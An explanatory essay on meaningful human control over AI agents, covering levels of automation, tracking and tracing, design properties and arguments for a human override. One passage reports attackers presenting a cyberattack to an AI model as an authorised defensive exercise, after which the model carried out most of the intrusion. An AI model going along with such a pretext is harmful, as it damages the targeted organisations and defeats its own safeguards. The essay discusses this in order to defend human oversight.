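# Meaningful human control and the human right to override AI agents with delegated authority

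## What control, authority and override mean

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough control over an AI system to be answerable for what it does. The phrase entered politics in 2013 in a debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Researchers have since applied it to cars, operating theatres and teams in which people and software divide the work. Many people, though not all, take it to mean that a human must always be able to overrule the machine. The dispute is hard to follow because its main words (control, authority, responsibility, override) have overlapping everyday meanings.

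An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over several steps and takes actions along the way, such as sending messages, changing records, spending money or steering a machine. A simpler program would return an answer and wait. The older literature mostly uses the term "autonomous systems", which Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, applies to systems that perform tasks independently, with little or no human help.

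Delegating a decision to an agent means giving it permission to make that decision without asking first. The permission is valid only if the person giving it has the right to do so, and it normally has limits. For example, a hospital ward manager might let an agent assign any qualified nurse to a vacant night shift, provided that nobody works more than 48 hours in the week. The agent has delegated authority within those limits, but it has no authority to cancel a nurse's holiday, even if the rota software would accept the change.

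### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Ability is what a person or an agent can do, and authority is what they are allowed to decide. A software agent's ability comes from its skill and from the logins and access rights it holds, while its authority comes from someone entitled to grant it. An agent that works through the ward manager's account can cancel every holiday on the ward, though it has no authority to cancel any. Authority can also exist without ability. The manager has the authority to overrule any assignment but cannot do so while asleep.

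Control is the degree to which a person actually shapes the outcome. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish report that a NATO team divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. The person needs a free choice among the possible courses of action, a means of changing the system's behaviour, and time to use it. They also need to understand the situation, understand the system, and be able to predict what the system will do. If the agent on the ward sends the manager forty assignments at five o'clock, and the manager must confirm them all by five past, the manager has a button and the authority to press it but very little control, because there are only seven and a half seconds for each nurse.

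Diplomats at the United Nations weapons talks call such arrangements "nominal human control". Boardman and McNeish explain this as the risk that a designer puts people into a system mainly to satisfy a policy, while giving them little or no influence over what happens. They also describe the human as a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a failure much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Control can also exist without authority. If the manager accepts every suggestion without reading it, the agent controls the whole rota even though nobody has given it permission to decide anything.

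Responsibility means answering for the outcome by explaining it, accepting blame where it is due, and putting things right. People can be responsible for outcomes over which they have little control. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in automated workplaces that gave operators very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. Delegating to an AI agent widens the gap between responsibility and control, because people can give the agent authority but remain responsible for what it does. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) starts from the premise that artificial agents have no legal position, so people must answer for what the agents do and need control in order to answer for it fairly.

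Engineers often use the word "responsible" in a weaker sense, for whichever party is carrying out a function at the moment. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses it this way when discussing aircraft. Pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at takeoff. They may give the vertical part to the automation in the climb, often hand over both while cruising, and may take either back for the descent. Inagaki calls this trading control. The autopilot is "responsible" for the course during the cruise because it is steering, but that does not determine who answers for a mistake. Inagaki recognizes that operators can easily lose track of who has which function, and imagines one asking whether a given function is meant to be theirs or the machine's.

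### Veto, stop, reversal and revocation

An override is a human act that stops, reverses or replaces an agent's decision or action. Replacement can be partial. Some aircraft have what Inagaki calls "supervisory override", in which a pilot who finds the autopilot's manoeuvre unsatisfactory adds force on the controls and then flies the manoeuvre together with the autopilot.

Overrides also differ in when they take effect:

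- A veto cancels an action before the agent carries it out. A customer who deletes a scheduled bank transfer on the evening before the payment date has vetoed it.
- A stop interrupts an action that is already under way, as when a shopper presses the red button on a moving escalator.
- A reversal undoes an action after it is complete. An office worker who restores a deleted file from the recycle bin reverses the deletion.

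Unlike these, revocation withdraws the agent's authority for the future and leaves its past decisions as they are. If a family asks its cleaner to return the house key, it revokes the cleaner's permission to enter, but the past month's visits were still authorized.

Each of these acts has its own preconditions. A veto requires advance notice and time to react. A stop requires an action that lasts long enough to interrupt and a safe condition to stop in, which an aircraft in flight lacks, unlike an escalator. Reversal is possible only while the effects can still be undone. On the ward, the manager can veto an assignment before the message reaches the nurse and can reverse it until the shift begins. Once the nurse has worked the night, only revocation is left, and it does not help that nurse. The claim that "a human can always override the agent" is therefore unclear unless it includes the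 kind of override and how late it can be used.

The means of overriding also differs from final authority, which is the right to have one's decision prevail when human and machine disagree. Any passenger can pull a train's emergency brake, but the railway's staff decide whether the train then moves on. Human-centred automation, a design principle for aircraft and control rooms, requires that the human remain the final authority over the automation. Inagaki finds this principle hard to maintain in systems that shift functions between human and computer as workload and conditions change, because one of them has to decide when to make the shift. Letting the computer decide may break the principle, while leaving the decision to the human may burden a person who is already overloaded. He argues that qualitative discussion cannot settle the matter and that mathematical models, simulations and experiments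 are needed.

### The ten levels of automation

Much of the literature locates human approval on a scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). That work dealt with the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, but the scale is now used far beyond that field. The table follows the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992 and Inagaki reprints. The right-hand column, added here, shows what happens at each level if the human does nothing.

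| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does the whole job | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Cuts the list down to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the human approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the human vetoes it within a set time | The action goes ahead |
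| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the human only on request | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the human if the computer so decides | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | The action has already happened |

Level 5 is the highest level at which the agent needs human approval to act. On the ward, an agent at that level proposes a nurse for the vacant shift and waits, so if the manager is called away, the shift stays empty. At level 6 the agent proposes the same nurse and assigns her in ten minutes unless the manager objects. The two designs can look identical on a screen, with one name and one button, but at level 6 the manager's silence counts as consent. The manager's control at level 6 depends almost entirely on how long the agent waits for an objection,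 and the scale sets no minimum. Ten minutes may be plenty for one assignment, but nobody could object within half a second, so a window that short would make level 6 work like level 7.

From level 7 upwards, the human only receives information, and is less certain to receive it at each step. At level 7 the computer always reports to the manager, at level 8 it reports only if the manager asks, and at level 9 it decides whether to report. An agent at these levels could still allow a stop or a reversal, because a manager who learns of an assignment at six o'clock can cancel it before the shift starts at nine o'clock. The scale doesn't cover such later overrides, who chose the level, or who answers for the result, so the level alone doesn't show whether human control is meaningful.

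Inagaki's example of level 4 shows that a system's level can hide how little chance a person has to decide. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system in airliners detects an approaching aircraft and issues an instruction such as "climb, climb, climb". Inagaki places it at level 4 because it cannot move the aircraft itself and pilots may disregard an instruction if they are definitely sure that it is wrong. But pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, so although the decision is formally theirs, they rarely have much to base it on.

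A single system can also operate at several levels at once. Inagaki uses a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) that separates gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Automation can be high in one of these functions and low in another. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the sensors may detect it immediately while the system holds back the fire bell until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or a set time has passed. The pilots still make every decision about the fire, but the automation determines when they hear the bell. The same thing can happen unnoticed on the ward. An agent that shows the manager three suitable nurses out of twelve is only at level 3 for selecting a decision, but it has already ruled out the other nine.

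Highly automating the last function, action, need not work against the human. Inagaki discusses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilots responded to a ground-proximity alert by climbing at full thrust, but did not retract the speed brake they had extended for the descent. He argues that an automatic mechanism to retract it could have prevented the crash and would have served the pilots' latest intention. No pilot would plausibly want full thrust and the speed brake together. Inagaki's proposal would give the machine authority over one narrow action in one recognisable situation.

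People outside engineering more often speak of a loop. A human "in the loop" must take some step before the system can act, as at levels 1 to 5. Boardman and McNeish describe a human "on the loop" as one who monitors the system and can intervene in real time, which they also call supervisory control. Level 6 fits this description, but level 7 fits only if the system's report arrives while the human can still stop the action. At levels 8 and 9 the human is on the loop only by chance, if at all, and at level 10 the human is "out of the loop". The match is rough because the loop terms describe a person's role while the system is running, whereas the scale describes what the person approves and is told. Boardman and McNeish warn that the image of a loop is clear but oversimplifies.

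It also leaves out everything that people do beforehand. Boardman and McNeish point out that real-time supervision may be impossible when an enemy cuts communications, when a defence against incoming fire has to respond too fast, or when there are more machines than supervisors can watch. People must then rely on prior control, such as limits on where, when and how a system may operate, and conditions under which it must abort. Van der Waa and colleagues go further and hold that a team can be under meaningful human control even if agents alone take all its actions during an operation. This requires that the team's behaviour fits human values and ethical guidelines and that the people feel in control, for example because they instructed the agents in advance and then see them comply. The last condition is doubtful, since the manager who confirms forty assignments in five minutes may also feel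 in control.

### From weapons to the workplace

Article 36, a British campaign group that works on the control of weapons, brought the term "meaningful human control" into circulation. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) examined the British government's policy on fully autonomous weapons and called for a positive obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. The group published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). British policy already held that the operation of weapons would always remain under human control. The word "meaningful" was meant to make that promise harder to satisfy. Article 36 (2015) told members of parliament that a person who presses a button when a computer gives the instruction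 does not exercise meaningful human control.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on what it meant. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, noticed that people were leaving out its final words, "over individual attacks". Some seemed to mean control over a weapon system as a whole, others over its critical functions, and others over each attack. UNIDIR accepted that any of these might be a valid reading and asked those who used the term to specify what was to be controlled. Governments also introduced their own variants. Those collected by Boardman and McNeish range from "appropriate human judgment" to "context-appropriate human involvement", the wording that Britain's defence ministry prefers.

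On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, although 163 states had called in October for negotiations on an instrument.

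Outside the military, the term was used first and most fully in automated driving, where a driver gives up part of the control and may still be blamed for a crash. Calvert traces how driving researchers adopted tracking and tracing, two conditions that philosophers had proposed for meaningful control. Tracking means roughly that the system responds to human reasons, and tracing means roughly that some person can answer for it. Medicine was slower to adopt the term. Surgical robots usually reproduce the movements of a surgeon, who supervises them hands-on and can override them in real time, so the surgeon still has both control and responsibility. Both fields have their own numbered scales of automation, and the same number means different things on each. At level 4 in driving, the car has full operational control and a human monitors from a distance at most. At level 4 in surgery, a robot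 performs an entire procedure under human supervision. At level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer suggests an action.

Van der Waa and colleagues applied the term to the division of work between people and agents. They studied teams in which a clinician and an agent divide decisions about patients during a simulated pandemic, with too few beds for everyone. UNIDIR's question also applies to civilian work like this. A ward manager might control each assignment an agent makes, the rules it follows in making them, or only whether the hospital uses it at all. A nurse with a complaint about one night shift would need to see a different person in each case.

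## When human control counts as meaningful

Counting approvals is a poor measure of human control. A ward manager who approves every assignment may have little influence over the rota, and a team may stay under human control while agents take all its actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which much of the later literature builds on or argues with. Under this test, a system must meet two conditions, tracking and tracing, which researchers studying driving later adopted.

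They started from dissatisfaction with the idea of a human in the loop. Such a person may influence some parts of a system but not others that matter more, or may know too little to do more than press a button on cue. Even someone who makes a real difference to the outcome may misjudge what the machine can do, or be unable to respond properly in the circumstances. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that people tend to accept passively whatever an automated system presents. A law that names someone as responsible does not solve the problem. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blaming a person who lacked them may be unfair and may also fail in court.

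### The root in guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their idea of control from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have causes. Some other philosophers hold that responsibility requires a special power to escape those causes. The compatibilist view suits the problem of autonomous machines better because it does not tie responsibility to a power that only humans have. On this view, people can remain responsible for a decision they hand to a machine.

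They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of "guidance control", which sets two conditions. One is that the process by which a person decides must be moderately responsive to reasons. A person using that process must be able, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble in the street and accept that there is good reason to help, but still be unable to leave the house. Because the phobia prevents the person from acting on that reason, the person is not responsible for staying indoors.

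The process must also be the person's own, meaning that they have taken responsibility for it. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin know that the method is random, so they cannot blame the coin. People who act on beliefs instilled by brainwashing never took responsibility for the process.

Neither condition requires that the person could actually have changed the outcome. For example, a guest might stay late at a party because a friend needs company, but would have set off for home if the friend had been cheerful. The guest controls the decision to stay even if, unknown to everyone, snow has blocked the only road. This control depends on how the guest's actual way of deciding would respond to other reasons. An override is a power to change what happens, so a theory based on this idea of control does not inherently require one.

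### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea of control from one mind to a human with a machine by treating the machine as part of the process through which people decide and act. A commander, an operator, a drone and its software form one decision-making system. The tracking condition requires this whole system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment separate the people from the effects.

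The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief is knowledge only if it would change with the facts. Let P be the statement that children are present at a target, and let M be the method a soldier uses to find out. M tracks P if two conditionals hold:

- If P were false and the soldier used M, then M would not indicate that P is true.
- If P were true and the soldier used M, then M would indicate that P is true.

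Both conditionals are about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record so far establishes neither. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well on new pictures, but only because it tracked the background and, by coincidence, most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

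A rota agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the manager wants rested nurses on the night shift, but the agent has data only on the hours worked on her ward. Its choices will look excellent until it counts a nurse who worked the previous night on another ward as fully rested.

To meet this condition, a system must track the facts and also follow the reasons people draw from them. A machine with perfect sensors and one fixed goal would fail the second requirement. If the children turn out to be young men carrying explosives, for example, the commander's reasons may change, and the system's behaviour should change with them.

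A system with modest abilities can meet the tracking condition if people arrange its surroundings well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still meet the condition on roads where separate lanes keep cyclists away from it. How reliably a system must respond to human reasons depends on its purpose, and designers have to set a threshold. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, and bases control more on how far the machine's behaviour stays aligned with the person's reasons than on a causal link between the two.

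### Tracing

The second condition develops the idea that the decision process must be the person's own. Philosophers already used the term "tracing" for cases where people lack control at the moment of harm but had it earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of an accident, but responsibility traces back to the choice to drink before driving home. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

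With autonomous systems, the chain runs through several people and machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that people may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects, for example by blaming them.

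The collision avoidance system in airliners can meet this condition even though pilots normally defer to it in an emergency. Pilots are supposed to check their equipment beforehand, or have others check it, to make sure it will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips the check and later has no way to avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to the skipped check. If the pilot checked properly and the fault lay in the design, responsibility may trace back to the designers, who also have a duty to make such checks feasible.

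Tracing fails when different people hold the two kinds of understanding. In the paper's military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Similarly, on the ward, the supplier could know that the rota agent has no data on hours worked elsewhere and expect managers to allow for this, while the manager accepts responsibility for the rota but believes that the agent has complete information. Both would be conscientious, but neither could properly be held responsible for the nurse's exhaustion.

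Official procedures alone do not solve this problem. Roorda argued that NATO's existing targeting procedures would keep autonomous weapons under control, because commanders would deploy them only where they behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be exercised in advance and at a distance, but doubt that commanders could make the judgments these procedures require. Before each deployment, a general would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, how easily an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once.

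### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires the system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. The reasons may come from operators, commanders, designers, programmers or legislators. One expert interviewed for *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* thought it was enough if either the operator or the robot's designer could meaningfully influence the situation.

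A drone's designers, following the law of war, might build it to refuse targets next to a hospital. If the commander orders a strike beside one and the operator wants to abandon the mission, a drone that refuses the strike and continues its patrol has followed neither of them. It may still be under meaningful human control, because it tracks the relevant reasons of the designers and of the legislators whose law they followed. The operator has no automatic claim to prevail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar distinction for cars, which should obey the traffic rules but perhaps not an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of them.

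Their own example of an unlawful attack, however, shows that meaningful human control is compatible with wrongdoing. A commander uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the law of war. They hold that this attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what she wants, and she knows what it is and that she will be held responsible for using it. Control in this case ensures that someone is to blame for the attack.

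The word "relevant" means different things in the two cases. In the hospital case, the relevant reasons are those that law and morality supply, while in the unlawful attack they are whatever the commander wants. These can differ even when everybody means well. A manager who wrongly believes that a nurse is rested, for example, has a motive for assigning her but no good reason to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that choosing the relevant reasons is a moral decision, and that people who agree on the tracking condition can disagree about whether a given system meets it. The condition therefore cannot settle a conflict between designer, commander and operator, and somebody has to decide on other grounds who has final authority.

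Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tried to make the choice less arbitrary by placing reasons on a scale of proximity to the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to brake is very close to the car's behaviour, the plan to get home safely is further away, and the norms of policy-makers and society are further still. Distant reasons are usually more complex and take effect through nearer ones, as a speed limit does through a driver's use of the pedals. Only the order of reasons matters, so the intention to steer a vehicle on Mars from Earth is still the nearest reason even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later. The scale helps designers notice people they might have forgotten, but it does not rank those people, and a reason's proximity does not determine whether it should prevail.

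Even when reasons do not conflict, they may not settle a choice. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that this underdetermination creates problems for both conditions. If two nurses have equally good claims to a free weekend, an agent that tracks every relevant reason still has to pick one, and nobody's reasons explain the pick.

### Four properties for designers

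These conditions are too abstract for engineers to build from directly. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, a Delft group that includes van den Hoven, turned them into four properties of a system in which humans and AI work together. They developed the properties through discussion across disciplines and illustrated them with two scenarios, a partly automated car and a hiring system that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The properties are reasoned proposals, and the scenarios do not test whether these properties improve control.

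The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain", the set of situations in which the system may morally be used. Car makers already define an operational design domain, such as certain roads in certain weather, and the human has to drive outside it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' version covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can drive a nail or injure a person, but only driving the nail falls within its moral domain. To draw the boundary, designers describe the physical setting and the relations between those involved, then use interviews, workshops and case reviews to find out which moral reasons are at stake.

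The AI agent must then stay inside the boundary. Some limits are easy to enforce, for instance by geofencing, which confines a machine to a mapped area. Another model is flight envelope protection, in which the machine restrains the human by blocking pilot commands that would take the aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to build in. Software can enforce a cap of 48 working hours, but "share the bad shifts fairly" gives it no exact limit to enforce. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the moral boundary will stay blurred and want humans to decide when the system should depart from it, and whether to use an AI agent at all.

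Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, object that nobody can list the relevant conditions in a complex environment with many unknowns. This is a strong objection to using the domain to alert people when they should step in, because the list will omit unforeseen situations. It is a weaker objection to using the domain to limit what an agent may do. A hospital can forbid its agent to act outside the listed situations without knowing what the others are, although the agent must still be able to recognise when a situation is not on the list.

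The second property is that humans and AI agents have compatible representations of the task, the setting and each other's abilities. If a driver believes the car is steering while the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody is steering. In hiring, the employer, the applicant and the software may each use a different definition of "teamwork".

The third property bears most directly on overrides. Humans must have both the ability and the authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering from earlier work by Flemisch and others:

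ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. (A later sentence in the paper reverses ability and authority, apparently by mistake.) Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A driver cannot choose a direction in a car without a steering wheel or, in practice, in a car that raises the alarm only at the last second. An employer who sees the candidates' scores only after the selection is over cannot control who is selected. AI agents can have ability and authority too, but the paper reserves responsibility for humans.

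Ability, authority and responsibility have no common unit, so the ordering is not arithmetic, but it helps to locate a fault. The manager who has five minutes to confirm forty assignments, for example, answers for all forty and may change all forty, so her authority matches her responsibility. If she can properly check only five in that time, her ability falls short of both. A second button would not give her more time or knowledge. The hospital could give her more time by sending the list at noon, or confine her authority and responsibility to the five difficult cases.

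If the hospital uses the second remedy and relieves the manager of the other 35 assignments, the ordering holds for her even if nobody else is responsible for them. Someone with the necessary ability and authority must therefore take them over, and a clear division of roles is one way to arrange that.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also say that final authority is not enough without the ability to exercise it, since the driver of a fully autonomous car may lose the skill and attention needed to take over. Their third property still includes a "reasonable mechanism for overruling the AI agent", which can mean correcting its behaviour, setting it new goals or delegating parts of the task.

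The fourth property strengthens tracing. People must be aware of their responsibility when they make morally significant decisions about a system, and it must be easy to find the human decisions that led to any consequence. This requires records of decisions on design, policy and use, because without them investigators might be unable to find the person responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that they require more than the 2018 account did.

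### Choosing in time, and controlling as a team

Van der Waa and colleagues report that a NATO research group, HFM-ET-178, defines meaningful human control as requiring that people be able to make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, so as to produce an effect they want or prevent one they do not want. "Informed" covers understanding and prediction, which are also among Boardman and McNeish's six dimensions of control. The time allowed ranges from seconds to months, so choices made while planning a mission or designing the system also count.

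Like tracing, the definition requires understanding, but it contains nothing like tracking. It covers what people can do, not whether the machine itself responds to good reasons. It also barely specifies which effect people must be able to influence. A hospital board that chose the rota agent's rules in January made an informed choice in time to influence the rota, but it may not have had time to influence one nurse's shift in June.

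Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, repeat the NATO wording but go further. For crucial choices, especially those about life, safety and social justice, they want humans to have final authority and be able to reject or alter the AI's output. If a doctor disputes a diagnostic system's conclusion, the system must offer a way to change it, and the doctor's version must take effect. They would let AI decide routine, low-risk matters alone. Liu and Xu attribute the principle of a human final say to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition includes it.

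Tsamados and colleagues question the picture of one human supervising one machine. They examine control during operation, especially of systems built on foundation models, which are large models trained on vast amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. They argue that supervision fails in a self-reinforcing way. A person who only watches gets little practice, becomes less alert to warning signs and trusts the machine too much, which makes them less able to step in when something goes wrong. Organisations often respond by adding more automation. An army investigation into the American Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces, found missing training standards, unclear procedures for autonomous operation, and operators who commonly lost track of what was in the air.

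One view treats control as the product of collaboration among several agents, human and artificial. People continually direct a conversational system through ordinary instructions, so human intervention is a normal part of its work and not reserved for emergencies. On this view, control depends on how well team members complement each other, and a fixed division of tasks may be too rigid when conditions change.

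Tsamados and colleagues make a good case in their review that supervision often fails, but this does not mean that human-AI teams do better, and they name obstacles that teaming has yet to overcome. A collaborative account of control also needs something like tracing, because somebody still has to answer for the result when control belongs to the whole team and some of its members cannot bear responsibility.

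### Does control require an override?

An airbag can satisfy both tracking and tracing even though nobody can override it. It inflates within a few hundredths of a second, faster than a person can react, and the release of gas can't be reversed. It can satisfy tracking because it inflates in a severe frontal collision but not when the driver merely brakes hard, and so responds to the reason people installed it. It can satisfy tracing if engineers at the manufacturer understand how it behaves and know that they will be held responsible for it.

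Systems do not meet these conditions automatically. In the 1990s, airbags in American cars killed children and small adults in minor crashes they would otherwise have survived. The airbags responded to the collision but not to who was sitting in front of them. Manufacturers made them inflate less forcefully and later added sensors that detect the occupant, which improved tracking without giving anyone a veto over deployment. Some cars also have a switch for turning off the passenger airbag before fitting a child seat. The switch lets people withdraw the airbag's permission to deploy before a trip, but it is useless during a crash.

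The reverse case is a person who has a stop button but cannot tell when to press it. This is close to what happened in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path and its driver died in the collision. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the brakes worked, and that pressing them in time would have prevented the crash. The car tracked the driver's immediate intentions perfectly, since it would have responded to any touch of the pedals. It did not track his more distant intention to arrive alive, because it detected neither the lorry nor the fact that he was in no state to intervene. They suggest that when a driver ignores repeated warnings, such a car could gradually slow down and stop itself in the emergency lane.

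The table applies each account to both cases. Some participants in the weapons debate hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, and the last row extends that position to other actions.

| Account | Airbag | Stop button whose holder cannot tell when to press it | Place of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | Can pass | The button adds nothing, though the system may pass without it | One means among several |
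| Four properties | Passes if redesign and recall count as overruling | Fails the third property | Some way of overruling is necessary |
| NATO definition | Passes if choices at the design stage count | Fails, because the choice is uninformed | One means among several |
| Control through collaboration | Has no operator to collaborate with | Fails as supervision often does | One means among several |
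| Human final say | Fails | Fails, because understanding is also necessary | Necessary for crucial choices |
| Human decision on each action | Fails | Fails, because nobody decided to start | Not enough, since a person must approve first |

The airbag's entry for the four properties depends on the period considered. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want humans to be able to influence the system throughout its operation. Nobody can influence the airbag during the crash, but over the life of the car the manufacturer can recall the airbag and change how it works. Their list of ways to overrule an agent includes setting new goals, which suggests they do not demand a veto over every action.

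Critics who find tracking and tracing too weak want a human closer to the act, as does Article 36, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, both critics of autonomous weapons, insist on a human decision close in time to each attack. For them, it is not enough that a system reliably follows its designers' reasons, because no person has considered the particular target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a decision made close to an attack can still be poorly informed, and that people can keep control despite distance and delay. They also concede that the weapons of their day would fail their test if left to start attacks unsupervised in a changing environment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a machine could ever pass, and whether a person is owed an individual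 human decision even if it could.

Tracking can make an override necessary in practice. This happens when the reasons for an action change after the agent has begun, the agent cannot detect the change, and a person can detect it in time to act. Without an override, the system will then continue doing what the relevant people no longer have reason to want. An airbag does not meet these conditions, because nothing relevant changes in the few hundredths of a second it takes to deploy, and nobody could act in that time. The rota agent often does. If a nurse whose shift starts at nine tells her manager at six that her child is ill, the agent has no information about this, and only someone who can reverse the assignment can correct the rota.

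## The case for an override that is always available

The ward manager needs a way to reverse the rota agent's assignment when she knows something that the agent does not. Many people want more than this. They hold that a human must be able to override an AI agent in every case, whether or not anybody can name in advance what might go wrong. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI agents make mistakes that their makers did not foresee.
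2. Only people can answer for the harm that results.
3. Nobody can fairly answer for harm that they could not prevent.
4. Once an agent is at work, an override is the last means of preventing harm.
5. Therefore a human must always be able to override the agent.

The argument combines a practical worry about safety with a moral worry about blame. Each premise contains much truth but needs a qualification, and these qualifications affect what "always" can mean in the conclusion.

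### Mistakes that nobody foresaw

Developers test a system in the situations they can think of, so their tests cannot rule out mistakes in situations they didn't foresee. Systems that keep learning after release are even harder to test. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that developers certify such a weapon based on its behaviour in testing, and that this behaviour may change in new combat conditions. An enemy can also mislead the weapon, for example with camouflage.

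An agent's built-in safeguards can fail together with the rest of it. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who studies authority in autonomous systems, discusses a cyberattack on about thirty organisations that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers presented the intrusion to the developer's model as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model carried out most of it. Oktenli concludes that safeguards inside a system share its blind spots, which is a reason to keep some means of stopping the system outside it.

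A human overseer will not necessarily do better. If the engineers who built the rota agent did not foresee a mistake, a manager who has never seen its code may not recognise it either. People also make mistakes, and sometimes they override an agent that was right.

Still, recognising a mistake is often much easier than predicting it. Perhaps no engineer imagined that the agent would assign a night shift to a nurse who is a patient on the same ward, but the manager will see the problem at once. However, she can catch only the mistakes that her own information reveals. If the agent's data omits a shift that a nurse worked on another ward last night, a manager who relies on the same data will also think the nurse is rested. Unforeseen mistakes therefore justify an override most strongly when the person has a source of information that the agent lacks.

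### Who answers, and for what

The claim that only people can answer for harm also holds for companies, except for compensation. A hospital can compensate an injured nurse even if no employee was at fault, and nobody needs an override for that. But the hospital can do the other parts of answering for harm only through particular people.

Those people need not be the ones at the controls. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, imagines a commander who sends a drone to attack a man in his thirties wearing a blue hat, but the drone strikes a civilian. If many men in the area fitted the description, or if the real target had no hat, responsibility lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with people who worked on the drone much earlier. DiNapoli assigns responsibility in each case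 without asking whether anyone could have recalled the drone in flight. So even if some human must answer for the strike, it doesn't follow that this human must have had an override.

The third premise, about fairness, connects answering for an agent's actions with being able to override it. Taken literally, the premise is too strong, because a person can be responsible for an outcome through an earlier choice, as the drunk driver is. A designer who could have tested the agent more thoroughly may fairly answer for its mistakes even if they never had a way to stop it.

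A defender of the override can reply that earlier choices make people answerable only for risks they could have known about, whereas the argument concerns mistakes that nobody foresaw. The designer would then have an excuse, and only someone who could see the mistake happening could have prevented it. But people who cannot foresee a particular mistake can still know that mistakes will occur. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. Such liability is more about compensation than blame, but a hospital board that knowingly lets an unpredictable agent run the rota can still be held answerable for that choice.

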